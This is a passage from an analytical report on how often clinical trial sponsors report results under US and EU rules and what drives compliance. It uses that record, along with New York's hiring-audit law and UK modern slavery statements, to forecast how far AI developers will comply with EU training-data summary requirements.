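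Delay certificates have a smaller effect. If DeVito and colleagues had counted the 666 trials with certificates as late instead of excluding them, the on-time rate would have dropped from 40.9% to about 35%.

### Which sponsors report

Long and Fox published their counts by sponsor type and research stage, so readers can calculate the rate for each group.

| Group | Trials due | Results within a year | Results at any time |
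|---|---|---|---|
| Industry | 5,889 | 49% | 73% |
| Universities, individuals and community bodies | 7,441 | 36% | 73% |
| National Institutes of Health | 405 | 45% | 97% |
| Other US government | 179 | 21% | 52% |
| Phase 1/2 | 1,166 | 42% | 74% |
| Phase 2 | 4,360 | 46% | 81% |
| Phase 3 | 2,238 | 57% | 83% |
| Phase 4 | 1,963 | 38% | 68% |
| No phase (mostly devices) | 3,820 | 30% | 63% |

Companies meet the deadline more often than universities do, but the two groups eventually report about the same share of their trials because universities more often post results after missing it. In the 2019 data, companies had missed the deadline for 913 trials and later posted results for 28% of them. Universities and other non-industry sponsors had missed it for 1,441 and later posted results for 43%. A company's overdue document is therefore less likely than a university's to be merely delayed.

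Industry-funded trials have long met the deadline more often than others. Duke Health's *Clinical Trial Sponsors Fail to Report Results to Participants, Public* (2015) broke down Anderson and colleagues' figures by funder. Within 12 months, 17% of industry-funded trials had reported, against 8.1% of NIH-funded trials and 5.7% of the rest. Because many of the industry trials were probably not required to report, the true rate for industry may have been as high as 31%.

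A sponsor's size predicts whether it reports results better than its type does. DeVito and colleagues divided the trials into four groups by how many trials their sponsors had registered. Sponsors with no more than 12 trials reported results on time for 21% of the trials that were due, and on time or late for 40%. For sponsors with more than 900, the rates were 66% and 91%. After adjusting for other trial characteristics, the odds of reporting on time were about 12 times as high for the largest sponsors as for the smallest, and about three times as high for industry as for universities and similar bodies.

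How well sponsors are organised probably explains much of this. A sponsor with a thousand trials can employ staff just to post results, while a small clinic may only ever post results once. Many universities were also unprepared. According to *Evaluating the current landscape of clinical trials registration and results reporting policies*, a survey published in 2018 found that only 35% of US academic organisations had a policy on reporting results.

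Large organisations didn't always report on time, however. As of 2019, Novartis had reported all 46 of its due trials on time, and AstraZeneca all 37. The Mayo Clinic, a well-known US hospital, had posted results for 45 of its 47 trials, but only ten by the deadline. Memorial Sloan Kettering, a cancer centre with a similar number of due trials, had met the deadline for 33 of 36, so a hospital could report most of its trials on time.

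Phase 3 trials have the best reporting record, and trials without a phase have the worst. Trials that follow approval have a weaker record than phase 3 trials, and among them, safety trials may be reported less often than trials of effectiveness. RAPS, a society for people who work in drug and device regulation, described a study of 76 completed trials that drug makers had owed or promised the regulator after approval. Overall, 76.3% had results on ClinicalTrials.gov, including 88.9% of the trials of how well the drug worked and 65% of the trials of its safety.

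### The European register

The European Union's simpler rule provides a second test. A 2012 Commission guideline required sponsors to post results on the EU Clinical Trials Register within 12 months of completing any drug trial, except most phase 1 trials. The rule covered trials back to 2004. Software delays pushed the deadline for overdue results to 21 December 2016. Sponsors who didn't comply faced no formal penalties.

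*Compliance with requirement to report results on the EU Clinical Trials Register* (Goldacre, DeVito and colleagues, 2018) found that, as of January 2018, results were due for 7,274 trials on the register and sponsors had posted them for 3,601 (49.5%). This rate includes results posted late, so the comparable American figure is the 63.8% from 2019.

The gap between companies and universities was far wider than in the United States. Commercial sponsors had reported results for 68.1% of their due trials, and non-commercial sponsors for 11.0%. The rate again rose with the sponsor's size, from 18.4% for trials whose sponsors had ten or fewer on the register to 77.9% for trials from the largest sponsors. Sponsors had reported results for 60.7% of due phase 3 trials, 49.2% of phase 2 trials and 31.8% of phase 4 trials.

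Sanofi had posted results for 110 of 111 trials, while the Charité hospital in Berlin had posted none of 63 and the Medical University of Vienna 8 of 166. But some universities reported more than some drug companies did. The University of Dundee had posted 50 of 61, and Eli Lilly only 41 of 86. Goldacre and colleagues concluded from the big drug companies' record that near-perfect reporting is practicable when the rule is unambiguous and covers every trial, but many universities reported almost nothing under the same rule.

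Some results missing from the register were public elsewhere. The researchers took a random sample of 100 trials with no results on the register and found results for 46 in journals and for five in other documents, such as reports. Those sponsors had still broken the rule, which exists so that readers can find results in one place and in a standard form. But the number of trials with no public results was perhaps half what the register suggested.

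Missing dates in the register, by contrast, made the reporting rate look higher. Of the 11,531 trials that every participating country had marked as finished, 3,392 (29.4%) had no completion date. Without one, nobody could tell when the results were due, so Goldacre and colleagues excluded these trials, and a sponsor that left the date blank was not counted as having missed the deadline for that trial. Only 22.1% of the undated trials that otherwise qualified had results, and including them all would have cut the overall rate from 49.5% to about 41%. US law makes this kind of omission less useful to sponsors, because if a sponsor never enters the actual completion date, the deadline runs from the date it originally predicted.

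## What made trial sponsors report

The same US law covered every trial in the American counts, yet the largest sponsors reported results for about nine in ten of the trials whose results were due, and the smallest for only four in ten. Something besides the law must have influenced whether sponsors reported. The possible influences are FDA warning letters, the need for FDA approval to sell a drug, pressure from funders, bad publicity, and having staff whose job is to post results.

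The evidence is strongest for letters about a particular trial, because sponsors that received one typically posted results within weeks. Tying reporting to drug approval may have had a larger effect, but the main study of it can't separate approval from other causes. The evidence for staffing and publicity is limited to a few before-and-after comparisons, and nobody seems to have measured the effect of funders' letters. The effect of fines is unknown because the FDA has never imposed one.

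### The steps towards a fine

The FDA must take several steps before it can fine a sponsor for missing results. Its staff first search the registry and the agency's own systems for trials that look overdue. No software can reliably identify which trials the law covers, so staff must check non-public documents on each one by hand, as FDA (2024) explained in its reply to a petition from the campaign group UAEM.

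If a sponsor seems to owe results, the FDA sends a pre-notice of noncompliance. In this letter, the FDA names the trial, asks the sponsor to submit whatever is missing, and requests a written answer within 30 days. The FDA then reviews the trial again. It allows more time if the sponsor is working on the results, and it may close the matter if, for instance, the company no longer exists. Otherwise it issues and publishes a notice of noncompliance, a formal finding that the sponsor has broken the law. The sponsor then has another 30 days to correct the violation.

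Daily fines can begin only after those 30 days. The statute allows up to $10,000 for all the violations in one proceeding, plus up to $10,000 for each further day they go uncorrected. Inflation adjustments had raised the daily maximum to $14,724 by late 2025, according to *Evaluating the current landscape of clinical trials registration and results reporting policies*. A sponsor that posted its results 100 days after receiving a notice could therefore face 70 days of daily fines, totaling up to $1.03 million. The FDA can also seek an injunction or a criminal prosecution.

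The FDA has rarely used these powers. Its public list, *Pre-Notices for Potential Noncompliance*, begins in 2013 and shows four letters that year, ten in 2014 and one in 2016, then none until February 2020. The FDA has sent them more often since, and Wicks and Clissold put the total at 232 by April 2026. A year earlier, the TrialsTracker showed more than 5,000 overdue trials. UAEM's petition had asked for at least 250 pre-notices a year, but the FDA refused to promise that many because it had other compliance work to fund.

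Public notices are much rarer. In July 2026, the FDA's *ClinicalTrials.gov* table of notices and penalties listed eight notices, the earliest from April 2021, and no fines. Seven of the notices can be matched by date to earlier pre-notices. The FDA took about nine months to go from pre-notice to notice in the three quickest cases and just over two years in the slowest, that of Mezzion Pharma. Sponsors given 30 days in a pre-notice therefore had about nine months or more before anything public happened. UAEM, which obtained some of the FDA's emails to sponsors, also found long gaps between the missed deadline and the first letter.

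The FDA attributes the lack of fines to the amount of work they require. It has to prove the violation, line up witnesses, and argue the case before an administrative judge if the sponsor asks for a hearing. The sponsor can then appeal to a departmental board and after that to a federal court. The agency says it aims to get sponsors to comply without going through this process, and it told UAEM that its policy had been effective.

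Russo (2026), in *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs*, reported that the FDA sent two more letters in October 2026, to Duchesnay and Addex Pharma, over missing trial results. They were almost certainly notices of noncompliance, which would bring the total to ten. The FDA had already sent Duchesnay a pre-notice, the step before a notice, dated 17 March 2026. Duchesnay's trial tested Diclegis, a drug for nausea in pregnancy, in adolescents. The company had entered results in the registry's submission system by June 2022 but had never completed the submission.

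### What the letters achieved

Reshma Ramachandran of the Yale School of Medicine and colleagues obtained the early pre-notices through a freedom-of-information request, and *FDA could do more to enforce ClinicalTrials.gov reporting requirements* (Craven, 2021) describes their findings. Between 2013 and April 2021 the FDA sent 58 pre-notices, one about a missing registration and 57 about missing results. The median time from letter to submission was 22 days.

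That is much faster than overdue sponsors normally report. In DeVito and colleagues' 2019 count, sponsors had later posted results for only 39% of the trials whose deadline they had missed, and some of those trials were up to 20 months overdue. If the 22-day median covers all 57 letters, about half the recipients posted within roughly three weeks. Few of them would probably have posted in those three weeks without a letter.

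The median may cover only the sponsors that eventually submitted, in which case it doesn't show what share of the letters worked. At least one sponsor, Acceleron Pharma, ignored its letter. It had completed a trial in June 2017, received a pre-notice in July 2020, and became the first sponsor to receive a public notice after failing to respond. There was also no comparison group, and Ramachandran could see no "rhyme or reason" in which trials the FDA had chosen. If the FDA tended to write to sponsors that were easy to reach, letters to the rest would be less effective.

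The public notices worked too, though more slowly. The FDA says that sponsors resolved the first five, and it later wrote to the sixth recipient, Italy's FADOI Foundation, that the foundation appeared to have addressed the issues. The closing letters came between three and a half and ten months after the notices. Some sponsors may well have taken longer than the 30 days after which daily fines become possible, but the letters don't say when the results arrived.

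Sponsors responded to an agency that had never fined anybody. One explanation is that a letter about a named trial makes a particular person responsible for the task and shows that someone has checked, so posting the results is less trouble than arguing. This would not hold for a sponsor with a strong reason to keep its results private, and the letters might stop working if sponsors came to expect that nothing would follow the second one.

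### The March 2026 reminders

In March 2026 the FDA sent automated email reminders to more than 2,200 companies and researchers, trying to get the effect of a letter with less work. *FDA prods more than 2,200 companies and universities*, published by the trial-reporting campaign TranspariMED, quotes the FDA's account to *Undark* magazine. Staff had searched the registry for trials that the law probably covered, that were more than a year past primary completion, and that had no results. They did not review each case, so recipients were left to work out whether they had to report. Some may already have submitted results that had not yet passed the National Library of Medicine's quality check.

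TranspariMED had suggested this approach to the FDA, and its founder, Till Bruckner, expected it to make hundreds of missing results public. He says similar nudges from European regulators have repeatedly raised reporting rates. Other advocates wanted the FDA to do more. Christopher Morten, who led the UAEM petition, feared the effort would be "more symbolic than substantive", and Holly Fernandez Lynch of the University of Pennsylvania called for fines.

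It is still unclear whether it worked. TranspariMED planned to obtain the list of recipients and check how many had since posted results, but it had not yet done that check when it updated its account in November 2026. The only figures so far are too early to show much, partly because results take time to clear the quality check before they appear. In an article first published in May, TranspariMED gave the TrialsTracker's share of missing results as 21.5%, compared with 22% in April 2025.

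The reminders put less pressure on sponsors than pre-notices do. They ask for voluntary compliance, start no formal process, and go to sponsors that no official has looked at individually. If half the recipients had posted within three weeks, as the pre-notice median would suggest, well over a thousand new sets of results would have reached the registry by late April. That would cut the number of missing results by about a quarter, a drop that would be easy to see in the tracker once the quality checks were done.

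### The tie to drug approval

A company needs FDA approval to sell a new drug in the United States. Under the 2007 law, it must certify with its application that it has met the registry requirements for its trials. Failing to certify this, or knowingly certifying it falsely, is a separate offence. The company therefore has to deal with missing results when it most wants the FDA's goodwill.

The delay certificates that some sponsors hold also tie reporting to approval. *FDA nudges sponsors, researchers to publish trial results* (Al-Faruque, 2026) quotes lawyers at Hogan Lovells who advise clients to submit a certificate if they have applied for approval or expect to do so soon. A company with a certificate can keep its results private while the FDA reviews the drug, but must report them within 30 days of approval.

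*Registration, results reporting, and publication bias of clinical trials supporting FDA approval* examined 142 trials behind the 37 psychiatric and neurological drugs that the FDA approved between 2005 and 2014. Companies had posted results for all 41 trials that came under the law, compared with 10 of the 101 earlier ones. They posted 32 of the 41 within 30 days of approval and missed that deadline for the other nine.

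Six of the 41 trials had negative or unclear results. Companies had often left such trials unpublished before the law, but they published all six in journals, one of them with a misleading interpretation.

The gap between 10% and 100% overstates the effect of approval. The earlier trials had no legal duty to post results, so the comparison measures the effect of the whole law, including the threat of fines and the publicity around it. Medical journals also began requiring registration in 2005, and campaigners were pressing for openness in the same years. Companies also had less to hide in the later trials, since 85% had positive results, compared with 71% of the earlier ones.

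The comparison also leaves out every drug that failed. A company that abandons a drug never files an application, so it never signs the certification and no approval starts the 30-day clock. The public most needs the registry for trials of these drugs, because no approved label or FDA review will describe them.

A fairer baseline for the 41 trials is other trials that the law covered. Long and Fox found that sponsors had eventually reported 81% of phase 2 trials and 83% of phase 3 trials, the two kinds that supported these approvals. By that comparison, the tie to approval would account for about 20 percentage points of the gain, and the law as a whole for the rest. Twenty may be a little low, because some of Long and Fox's trials also supported approvals.

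Other evidence is consistent with roughly that effect. Sponsors report a smaller share of their phase 4 trials, which they run when approval is no longer at stake, than of their phase 3 trials. The FDA also described a "high degree of compliance" in more than 430 inspections of sponsors between 2017 and October 2023. In registry counts, however, a quarter to a third of due trials had no results. The inspected sponsors were probably unusual, which would explain the difference, since many FDA inspections check trials that support an application.

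### Staff, publicity and funders

Universities rarely need FDA approval, so something else must explain their improvement. Many have hired people to help with reporting. A 2023 survey in *Evaluating the current landscape* repeated questions that the same universities and hospitals had answered in 2016–2017. The median staff time for registering trials and posting results had risen from 0.08 of a full-time post, about three hours a week, to half a post. The share with a policy on reporting results had nearly doubled, to 68%.

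Afterwards, the Medical University of South Carolina hired a full-time administrator for the registry, built checks into its ethics review, and reported a 98% increase in compliance after 12 months. Johns Hopkins hired three people, adopted a formal policy and also reported a significant improvement. Both changed several things at once, so it is hard to tell which changes helped, and universities that saw no improvement would have had less reason to publish their results.

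The survey has a similar weakness. Only 162 of the 249 organisations answered, and those with someone in charge of trial records were the most likely to. It also didn't compare each organisation's staffing with its reporting rate. In the national counts, the share of trials reported on time barely changed between 2019 and 2022, though universities were adding staff over roughly that period. The share reported at all did rise, as one would expect if the new staff worked mostly on old, overdue trials.

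Some of that hiring may be a response to publicity. The health news site STAT published compliance figures for 40 named institutions, and a follow-up in 2020 found large gains at the same ones. Like the universities' own accounts, the follow-up had no comparison group, and institutions with bad records have the most room to improve. The TrialsTracker ranks every sponsor, so anyone can now make similar comparisons.

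UAEM's recent campaign suggests that publicity may achieve little in a short time. The 39 sponsors it wrote to improved by an average of 2.17% in about three months. If that means percentage points, a sponsor with 100 due trials would have posted results for about two more. UAEM reported that some sponsors improved notably, while others stood still or got worse. The campaign's figures run only to March 2026, so the FDA's reminders at the end of that month can't explain much of the gain. The gain was faster than the national trend, but UAEM had picked sponsors with a lot of overdue results and did not report how similar sponsors fared without a letter.

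Campaigners can also put pressure on the regulator. Bruckner (2026), in *European Medicines Agency takes multiple steps to improve clinical trial reporting*, writes that an academic study found half of medicine trials in Europe were breaking a new transparency law. In June 2026, 20 health groups wrote to the European Medicines Agency about the breaches. The agency announced measures in July and had begun carrying them out by November. This shows that public pressure can change a regulator's plans within weeks, though it's too soon to know whether sponsors have responded.

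Funders could in principle put the most pressure on universities, since the 2007 law allows the US government to withhold grant money over missing results. But the main funder, the NIH, did little for years, and an inspector general concluded in an August 2022 audit that it had not ensured that trials it ran or funded followed the reporting rules. The NIH has since sent more than 300 letters about potential noncompliance to organisations that hold its grants, and has said it will take enforcement action if needed.

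How those organisations responded is unknown. The letters resemble the FDA's pre-notices but also threaten the loss of funding, so they may have worked at least as well. The FDA had sent no pre-notices to federal agencies by April 2021, so trials that the NIH itself ran faced no outside enforcement.

### Suppression or broken process

People who follow trial reporting disagree about why so many results are missing. When the FDA announced its reminders, its commissioner at the time, Marty Makary, said that "far too often" companies were "suppressing unfavorable clinical trial results". Wicks and Clissold mostly blame broken processes. The Hogan Lovells lawyers told Al-Faruque much the same, adding that many sponsors don't know they have to report, or focus on publishing in a journal and forget the registry.

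The dispute matters for policy because the remedies differ. A sponsor that forgot needs a reminder and someone on staff to do the reporting, and a large fine would add little. A sponsor hiding a failed trial will ignore reminders and report only if the penalty exceeds the loss it expects from disclosure.

Makary's best evidence comes from the neuropsychiatric study's data from before the law. Of the 101 trials, 29 had disappointing results, and all ten trials that never reached a journal were among those 29. If trials had gone unpublished by chance, the probability that all ten would be disappointing ones is about one in a million. Staff turnover doesn't explain the pattern, because it affects successful and failed trials alike.

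That pattern doesn't prove concealment. Journals prefer striking results, and researchers may not bother to write up a treatment that didn't work. TranspariMED thinks this failure to write up results is the usual problem in universities, where a failed trial does little for anyone's career. The registry, unlike a journal, accepts every result that passes its quality check, so selective publication in journals doesn't show that sponsors are selective about what they post on the registry.

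The registry counts by sponsor size fit the lawyers' account better. The big drug companies have the best reporting records. If suppression were the main cause, they should have the worst, because they have share prices to protect and the most to lose from a failed trial. The largest group of due trials belonged to universities and other non-commercial bodies, which have no shareholders. The quick answers to pre-notices also suggest that many sponsors were not determined to hide anything, although a company that withheld results only because nobody was looking might also comply after the first letter.

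Duchesnay's case shows how hard it is to judge motive from a single trial. The company had already entered its results into the system, so it looks as if it had lost track of a half-finished task. But the pre-notice in March specified the missing step, and the FDA still wrote again in October. That makes a simple lapse less convincing, though the submission could also have been stuck in quality control.

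Comparing the trials that a single sponsor did and didn't report would show whether the cause was poor process, suppression, or ignorance of the law. Suppose a company owes results for 40 trials, of which 30 went well and 10 went badly, and it hasn't posted results for eight. If the cause is poor process, about six of the eight should have gone well and two badly. If the company is suppressing bad results, most or all of the eight will have gone badly, and it will have posted its successes on time. A sponsor that doesn't know the law exists would miss nearly all its deadlines, however the trials went.

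Researchers could use the March 2026 reminders to run the test on a large scale, comparing the results that sponsors posted afterwards with those that other sponsors had posted on time, matched for phase and type of sponsor. If the late results are no worse, forgetfulness is the better explanation for those sponsors. Sponsors that still post nothing are harder to study, because outsiders can't see their results and any sponsor intent on hiding a failure would be among them. But for many of these products, the FDA holds confidential data that companies submitted while developing the drug or applying for approval, so it could check whether the trials with results still missing are mostly the ones that failed.

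## How far the clinical trial record applies to AI developers

Trial sponsors eventually reported about three-quarters of the trials whose results were due, and about two-fifths on time. The simplest forecast is that AI developers will comply at the same rates. This method is called reference-class forecasting. Forecasters take the rate at which something happened in similar past cases, then adjust it for stated differences between those cases and the new one.

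The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky developed the theory behind the method. They found that people who judge a plan by its details tend to underestimate its cost and duration, even when they could look up how similar plans turned out. Suppose a city expects to build a tram line in four years, but ten comparable lines took six years on average. The city should start from six years and shorten the estimate only for specific reasons, such as already owning the land.

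Choosing a comparison group for AI developers is hard because each developer belongs to many groups with different compliance rates. A developer is a company with a legal duty to publish something, but it may also be very large or expect to be sued over what it publishes. The clinical trial record is useful only if the factors that determined whether trial sponsors reported also apply to developers.

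### Six points of comparison

| | Trial sponsors | AI developers | Effect on publishing a summary | Effect on filling it in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of parties | Thousands | Some dozens under EU law | Raises it | Raises it slightly |
| Capacity | From drug companies to single clinics | Mostly well-funded companies | Raises it | Raises it slightly |
| The document | Detailed tables that registry staff check | A six-page form that developers post themselves | Raises it | Lowers it |
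| Reason to withhold | Some trials disappoint | Copyright claims threaten most models | Little effect | Lowers it a lot |
| Public register | Lists nearly every trial | None | Lowers it | Little effect |
| Benefit that depends on filing | Drug approval, for some trials | None | Lowers it | Lowers it |

A small group is easier to supervise. The FDA's 232 pre-notices reached only a fraction of the sponsors with missing results. With the same number of letters, a regulator could write about seven times to each of the 30-odd companies that the European Commission contacted in August 2026. The advantage is smaller in California, whose law probably covers many more firms.

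Size was the best predictor of reporting among trial sponsors, and most developers of large models can afford to hire whoever they need. But help with paperwork doesn't guarantee that sponsors report results. In *Towards full clinical trial registration and results publication*, Swiss researchers followed 473 trials that had to be registered. Academics registered 99% of the trials that a specialist trial unit supported. Investigators who hadn't registered blamed a lack of time, knowledge or enforcement. Yet only about 3% of the completed academic trials had results in a registry, against 54% of the industry ones. Unlike registration, which only requires a form, reporting results requires analysis and a willingness to disclose them.

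The European summary looks more like registration, except for the list of crawled domains, which a developer must compile from its own records. Developers can also publish a vague summary on their own websites because nobody checks it first, whereas staff at ClinicalTrials.gov review each set of results and would probably send vague tables back to the sponsor. DeVito and colleagues cite earlier research that found the posted results generally of high quality and in many ways more complete than journal articles.

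Trial sponsors and AI developers differ most in their reasons for withholding information. A sponsor has something to hide in only some of its trials, but a developer that crawls the web without permission risks copyright claims over nearly every model. The developer can reduce that risk by publishing a summary that omits the domains it crawled, whereas a sponsor can't easily post a failed trial without revealing the failure. Copyright risk should therefore do little to deter developers from publishing a summary, but much to deter them from filling in the whole form.

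Without a register of covered models, a developer that fails to publish documentation is less likely to be caught. This matters less for the best-known models because their developers announce them, whereas a company that abandons a drug has no reason to publicise the trial. The models the public doesn't know about are mostly small ones near the threshold for coverage and modified versions of other companies' models.

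EU law has no equivalent of the certification that drug companies must submit with an application for approval. A developer releases its model first, and the Commission can restrict it only afterwards.

Most of the leading AI developers are American or Chinese, and the EU may find it harder to make foreign companies comply. The trial evidence on this is mixed. DeVito and colleagues compared other trials with those run entirely inside the United States, adjusting for other characteristics. Trials run entirely outside the country had less than half the odds of being reported, but trials with sites both inside and outside it had nearly twice the odds. A multinational with European offices and customers is more like the trials with sites in both places, while a developer that reaches Europe only by posting its model weights online is more like the trials run entirely abroad.

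### Which trials are the best match

The base rate depends heavily on which trials the forecaster picks. Trials behind a drug approval have the best record, though their compliance rate varies with the test used. *Clinical trial transparency and data sharing among biopharmaceutical companies* (Axson, Mello and colleagues, 2021) examined drugs and biological products that the FDA approved in 2016 and 2017. A product passed only if its sponsors had registered every applicable trial within 21 days of its start and posted all results that were due within 30 days of approval. Of 55 products, 32 (58%) passed.

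A single late trial made a product noncompliant, so the compliance rate for individual trials was higher than the rate for products. For three-quarters of the products, at least 71% of trials complied. Company size also mattered. The 20 largest drug companies by market value had a median compliance score of 100%, compared with 57% for the others. About a quarter of the smaller companies scored zero, even though they were asking the FDA for approval they badly wanted.

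Sponsors have quite a different record of reporting results for trials that begin after approval. *Analysis of Postapproval Clinical Trials of Therapeutics* covers 300 such trials that had ended. Sponsors had posted results for 204 of them (68%), but they posted results less than 12 months after primary completion for only 27 of the 300 (9%).

| Trials | On time | At any time |
|---|---|---|
| All due trials, 2022 (Long and Fox) | 41.5% | 73.5% |
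| Largest sponsors, 2019 (DeVito and colleagues) | 66% | 91% |
| Smallest sponsors, 2019 (DeVito and colleagues) | 21% | 40% |
| Behind neuropsychiatric approvals, 2005–2014 | 78%, within 30 days of approval | 100% |
| Behind approvals in 2016–2017 (Axson and colleagues) | 58% of products, counting every trial | not counted |
| Of drugs already approved (*Analysis of Postapproval Clinical Trials of Therapeutics*) | 9% | 68% |

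The starting rate depends on which group of trials a forecaster chooses. It ranges from 40% to 100% for publishing at any time and from 9% to 78% for publishing on time, so a forecaster who wanted a particular answer could find a group of trials to support it.

Large AI developers resemble large drug companies, but in the trials behind drug approvals, those companies filed while they were waiting for permission to sell. An AI developer on release day is more like a drug company after approval. Its product is already on the market, and the document brings it no further benefit. The best match for a large developer therefore lies somewhere between the largest sponsors and the trials run after approval. That gives a range of 68% to 91% for publishing at any time and 9% to 66% for publishing on time. For small developers, the smallest sponsors are the obvious starting point.

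Sponsors were also more likely to publish results in forms they controlled. According to *Reporting bias in clinical trials*, a study of heart and diabetes drugs approved between 2005 and 2014 found that 92% of the 183 trials behind them had appeared in a journal, but only 54% had results on the registry. Some of those trials predated the duty to post, which explains part of the difference. The reports and web pages that AI developers write about new models are their equivalent of journal articles, and counting them as the required summaries would overstate compliance.

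### New York's law on hiring tools

Clinical trials are the best-measured case, but a New York City law is closer in subject to AI documentation. Local Law 144, which took effect in July 2023, covers employers that use certain automated tools to screen job candidates or choose people for promotion. These employers must have an independent auditor test the tool for bias each year, post a summary of the results on their websites, and tell candidates that they use the tool. Fines range from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day.

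The audit compares how often the tool selects people of each sex and race. Its main measure is the impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by the highest rate of any group. If a tool passes 30% of men and 21% of women, the ratio for women is 0.7. US regulators generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of discrimination that deserves a closer look. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer with a ratio of 0.7 complies if it publishes the figure, but publishing it may give a rejected candidate grounds to sue.

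For *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), 155 students searched for audit reports and notices from 391 employers in the autumn of 2023. They spent up to 30 minutes on each employer, as a determined job seeker might, and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. Of the 267 employers with openings in New York at the time, 14 (5%) had posted an audit report and 12 (4%) had posted a notice.

The noncompliance rate may be well below 95%, because the law covers a tool only if the employer relies on it alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other judgments. The employer decides whether its use meets that test, so two companies could use the same software and only one of them would need an audit. Wright and colleagues call the result "null compliance", meaning that outsiders can't tell whether a missing document breaks the law. The search did not show how many of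 the 267 employers used a covered tool. If half did, 10% of those complied. If only one in ten did, about half complied.

Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' emails, 23 said the law did not apply to them. Another company said it used such tools elsewhere but had chosen not to use them for jobs in New York.

There is also some evidence of deliberate withholding. In interviews for a companion study, several audit firms said that clients had paid for an audit of a covered tool and then declined to post it. One employer took down a report that showed ratios below 0.8 in two places, though it may have stopped using the tool. Only nine of the 386 ratios in the reports that remained public were below 0.8, whereas auditors said that many tools on the market, if not most, fail that test. Wright and colleagues suggest that lawyers may advise clients not to post because the fine is the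 smaller risk. The fine of $1,500 a day comes to $547,500 a year, and a discrimination case can cost much more.

Little had changed a year later. By November 2024, after hundreds of hours of searching, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues had found 44 reports covering 116 audits (*Auditing the Audits*, 2025). They found audits for about 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest US companies by revenue. The city keeps no public collection of the reports, and employers often replaced an old audit with a new one at the same web address, so the old one was lost unless somebody had saved it.

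The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, reviewed the city's supervision from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it ineffective, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The responsible department had checked 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff checked the same companies and found at least 17 potential ones. When the staff phoned the city's hotline with test complaints, 75% of the calls never reached the department.

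Timko and Schmidt explain in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that all 32 companies had already published an audit. The 17 potential problems therefore concerned matters such as the audit's method, the auditor's independence and how the employer had posted the results. They are not evidence about employers that posted no audit. The department accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It declined to set up a process for finding noncompliance beyond complaints, saying it saw no evidence that the problem was widespread and citing limited resources.

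This weakens the argument that having few parties to supervise guarantees close supervision. The department had only 32 companies on its list and still missed nearly everything the Comptroller's staff found. The Commission can impose larger fines and has more expertise, but it too will have to judge whether documents are good enough, which is harder than noticing that they are missing.

The lack of disclosure by New York employers is a poorer guide to how the largest AI developers will behave. An employer can plausibly say that the law doesn't cover its software because the software only advises a recruiter, but OpenAI can hardly argue that its main language models are not general-purpose. Null compliance is more likely among small developers and companies that modify existing models. The motive for withholding is more similar, since in both cases the required document can be used as evidence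 against whoever publishes it.

### Modern slavery statements

The UK's Modern Slavery Act 2015 requires organisations that do business in the UK and turn over at least £36 million a year to publish an annual statement on forced labour in their operations and supply chains. The Act sets no publication deadline and few requirements for content, according to Travers Smith's *Modern Slavery Act*. The government can ask a court to order a company to publish but has never done so, as the law firm Watson Farley & Williams notes.

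About half of organisations complied with the UK Modern Slavery Act at the lowest level, which is publishing a statement at all. *UK Modern Slavery Act Non-Compliance UK Organisations a year overdue* (Wallis, 2018) reported that in April 2018 researchers could find no statement from 9,627 of the 18,939 organisations (50.8%) that should have published one by then. The share without a statement had been 50.6% seven months earlier. *UK Modern Slavery Act* (Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, 2021), which assessed more than 16,000 statements, put persistent noncompliance at 40% of companies.

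Far fewer met the duty's formal requirements. CEO Review's *2019 Modern Slavery Act update* (2019) reported that 8.7% of organisations in scope met the minimum criteria. That figure came from TISCreport, which offers paying members a check of their statements and so gains if companies worry about them. Even if the true figure were two or three times as high, most published statements would have failed to meet the criteria.

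The largest companies now describe their modern slavery policies well but give much less evidence of acting on them. In *We Scored Every FTSE 350 Modern Slavery Statement*, Gad and Young (2026) used a tool they had built to score statements from big companies listed in London. The statements averaged almost 90% for describing policies and commitments, but 37% for evidence that the policies had led to action. The 18 technology companies averaged 22% on evidence, the lowest of any sector, while makers of everyday consumer goods, which investors watch most closely, averaged 59%. The tool's judgments may be rough, and a company can do more than it writes down, but the gap between the policy and evidence scores is too large for scoring error alone to explain.

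Many companies also leave out the measurable part of their disclosures. In the UK government's *Data about the modern slavery statement registry*, 13,544 organisations said their 2025 statements covered policies, but only 7,628 (56% as many) said theirs covered performance indicators. The organisations reported this themselves, and the registry is voluntary, so the more careful companies are probably over-represented.

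The reporting duty in the UK Modern Slavery Act is much weaker than the European duty on AI, which has a deadline, a detailed template and large fines. The British government is trying to narrow the gap with a bill, introduced on 30 June 2026, that would prescribe more of the content of reports and add financial penalties (GoodCorporation, *UK Modern Slavery Act reporting set to become more demanding*, 2026). The British record is best treated as a low estimate of what large companies do when a regulator asks for a document and never follows up.

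### Starting estimates

These records are enough to forecast what share of the general-purpose AI models released in the EU since August 2025 will have met each level of compliance by August 2027, before counting any training summaries.

If large developers release two-thirds of those models and behave like the largest trial sponsors, while the rest behave like the smallest, developers would eventually publish summaries for 74% of the models and publish on time for 51%. The real share released by large developers is unknown. If it were half, these figures would fall to about 66% and 44%.

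The differences between sponsors and developers roughly cancel out in an estimate of whether developers will publish at all. Developers have a short form to fill in and the regulator can write to all of them, but there is no register and they do not have to wait for approval. The estimate for publishing on time should drop well below 51%, because a sponsor has a year to report, while a developer has to publish by the day of release and faced no fines for the first year.

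The share of AI summaries that will be complete is harder to estimate. Based on the British count, it would be about 9% of those due. In New York, the Comptroller's staff identified no fault in at least 15 of the 32 published audits. If the same proportion held for AI summaries and developers published 75% of those due, about 35% of those due would be complete. Copyright gives developers a stronger motive to leave blanks than most companies had in either case, so a figure in the lower half of the 9% to 35% range seems more likely.

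None of these records measured accuracy. Most published summaries probably contain no serious falsehood, because a vague summary is easy to keep truthful and a developer that lies risks being exposed by its own staff. This estimate comes from reasoning about motives, not from a measured rate of false summaries.

| Level | Starting estimate | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|
| Published at any time | 75% of covered models | 55–90% |
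| Published on time | 35% of covered models | 15–60% |
| Complete | 15% of covered models | 5–40% |
| Accurate | 85% of published summaries | 50–95% |

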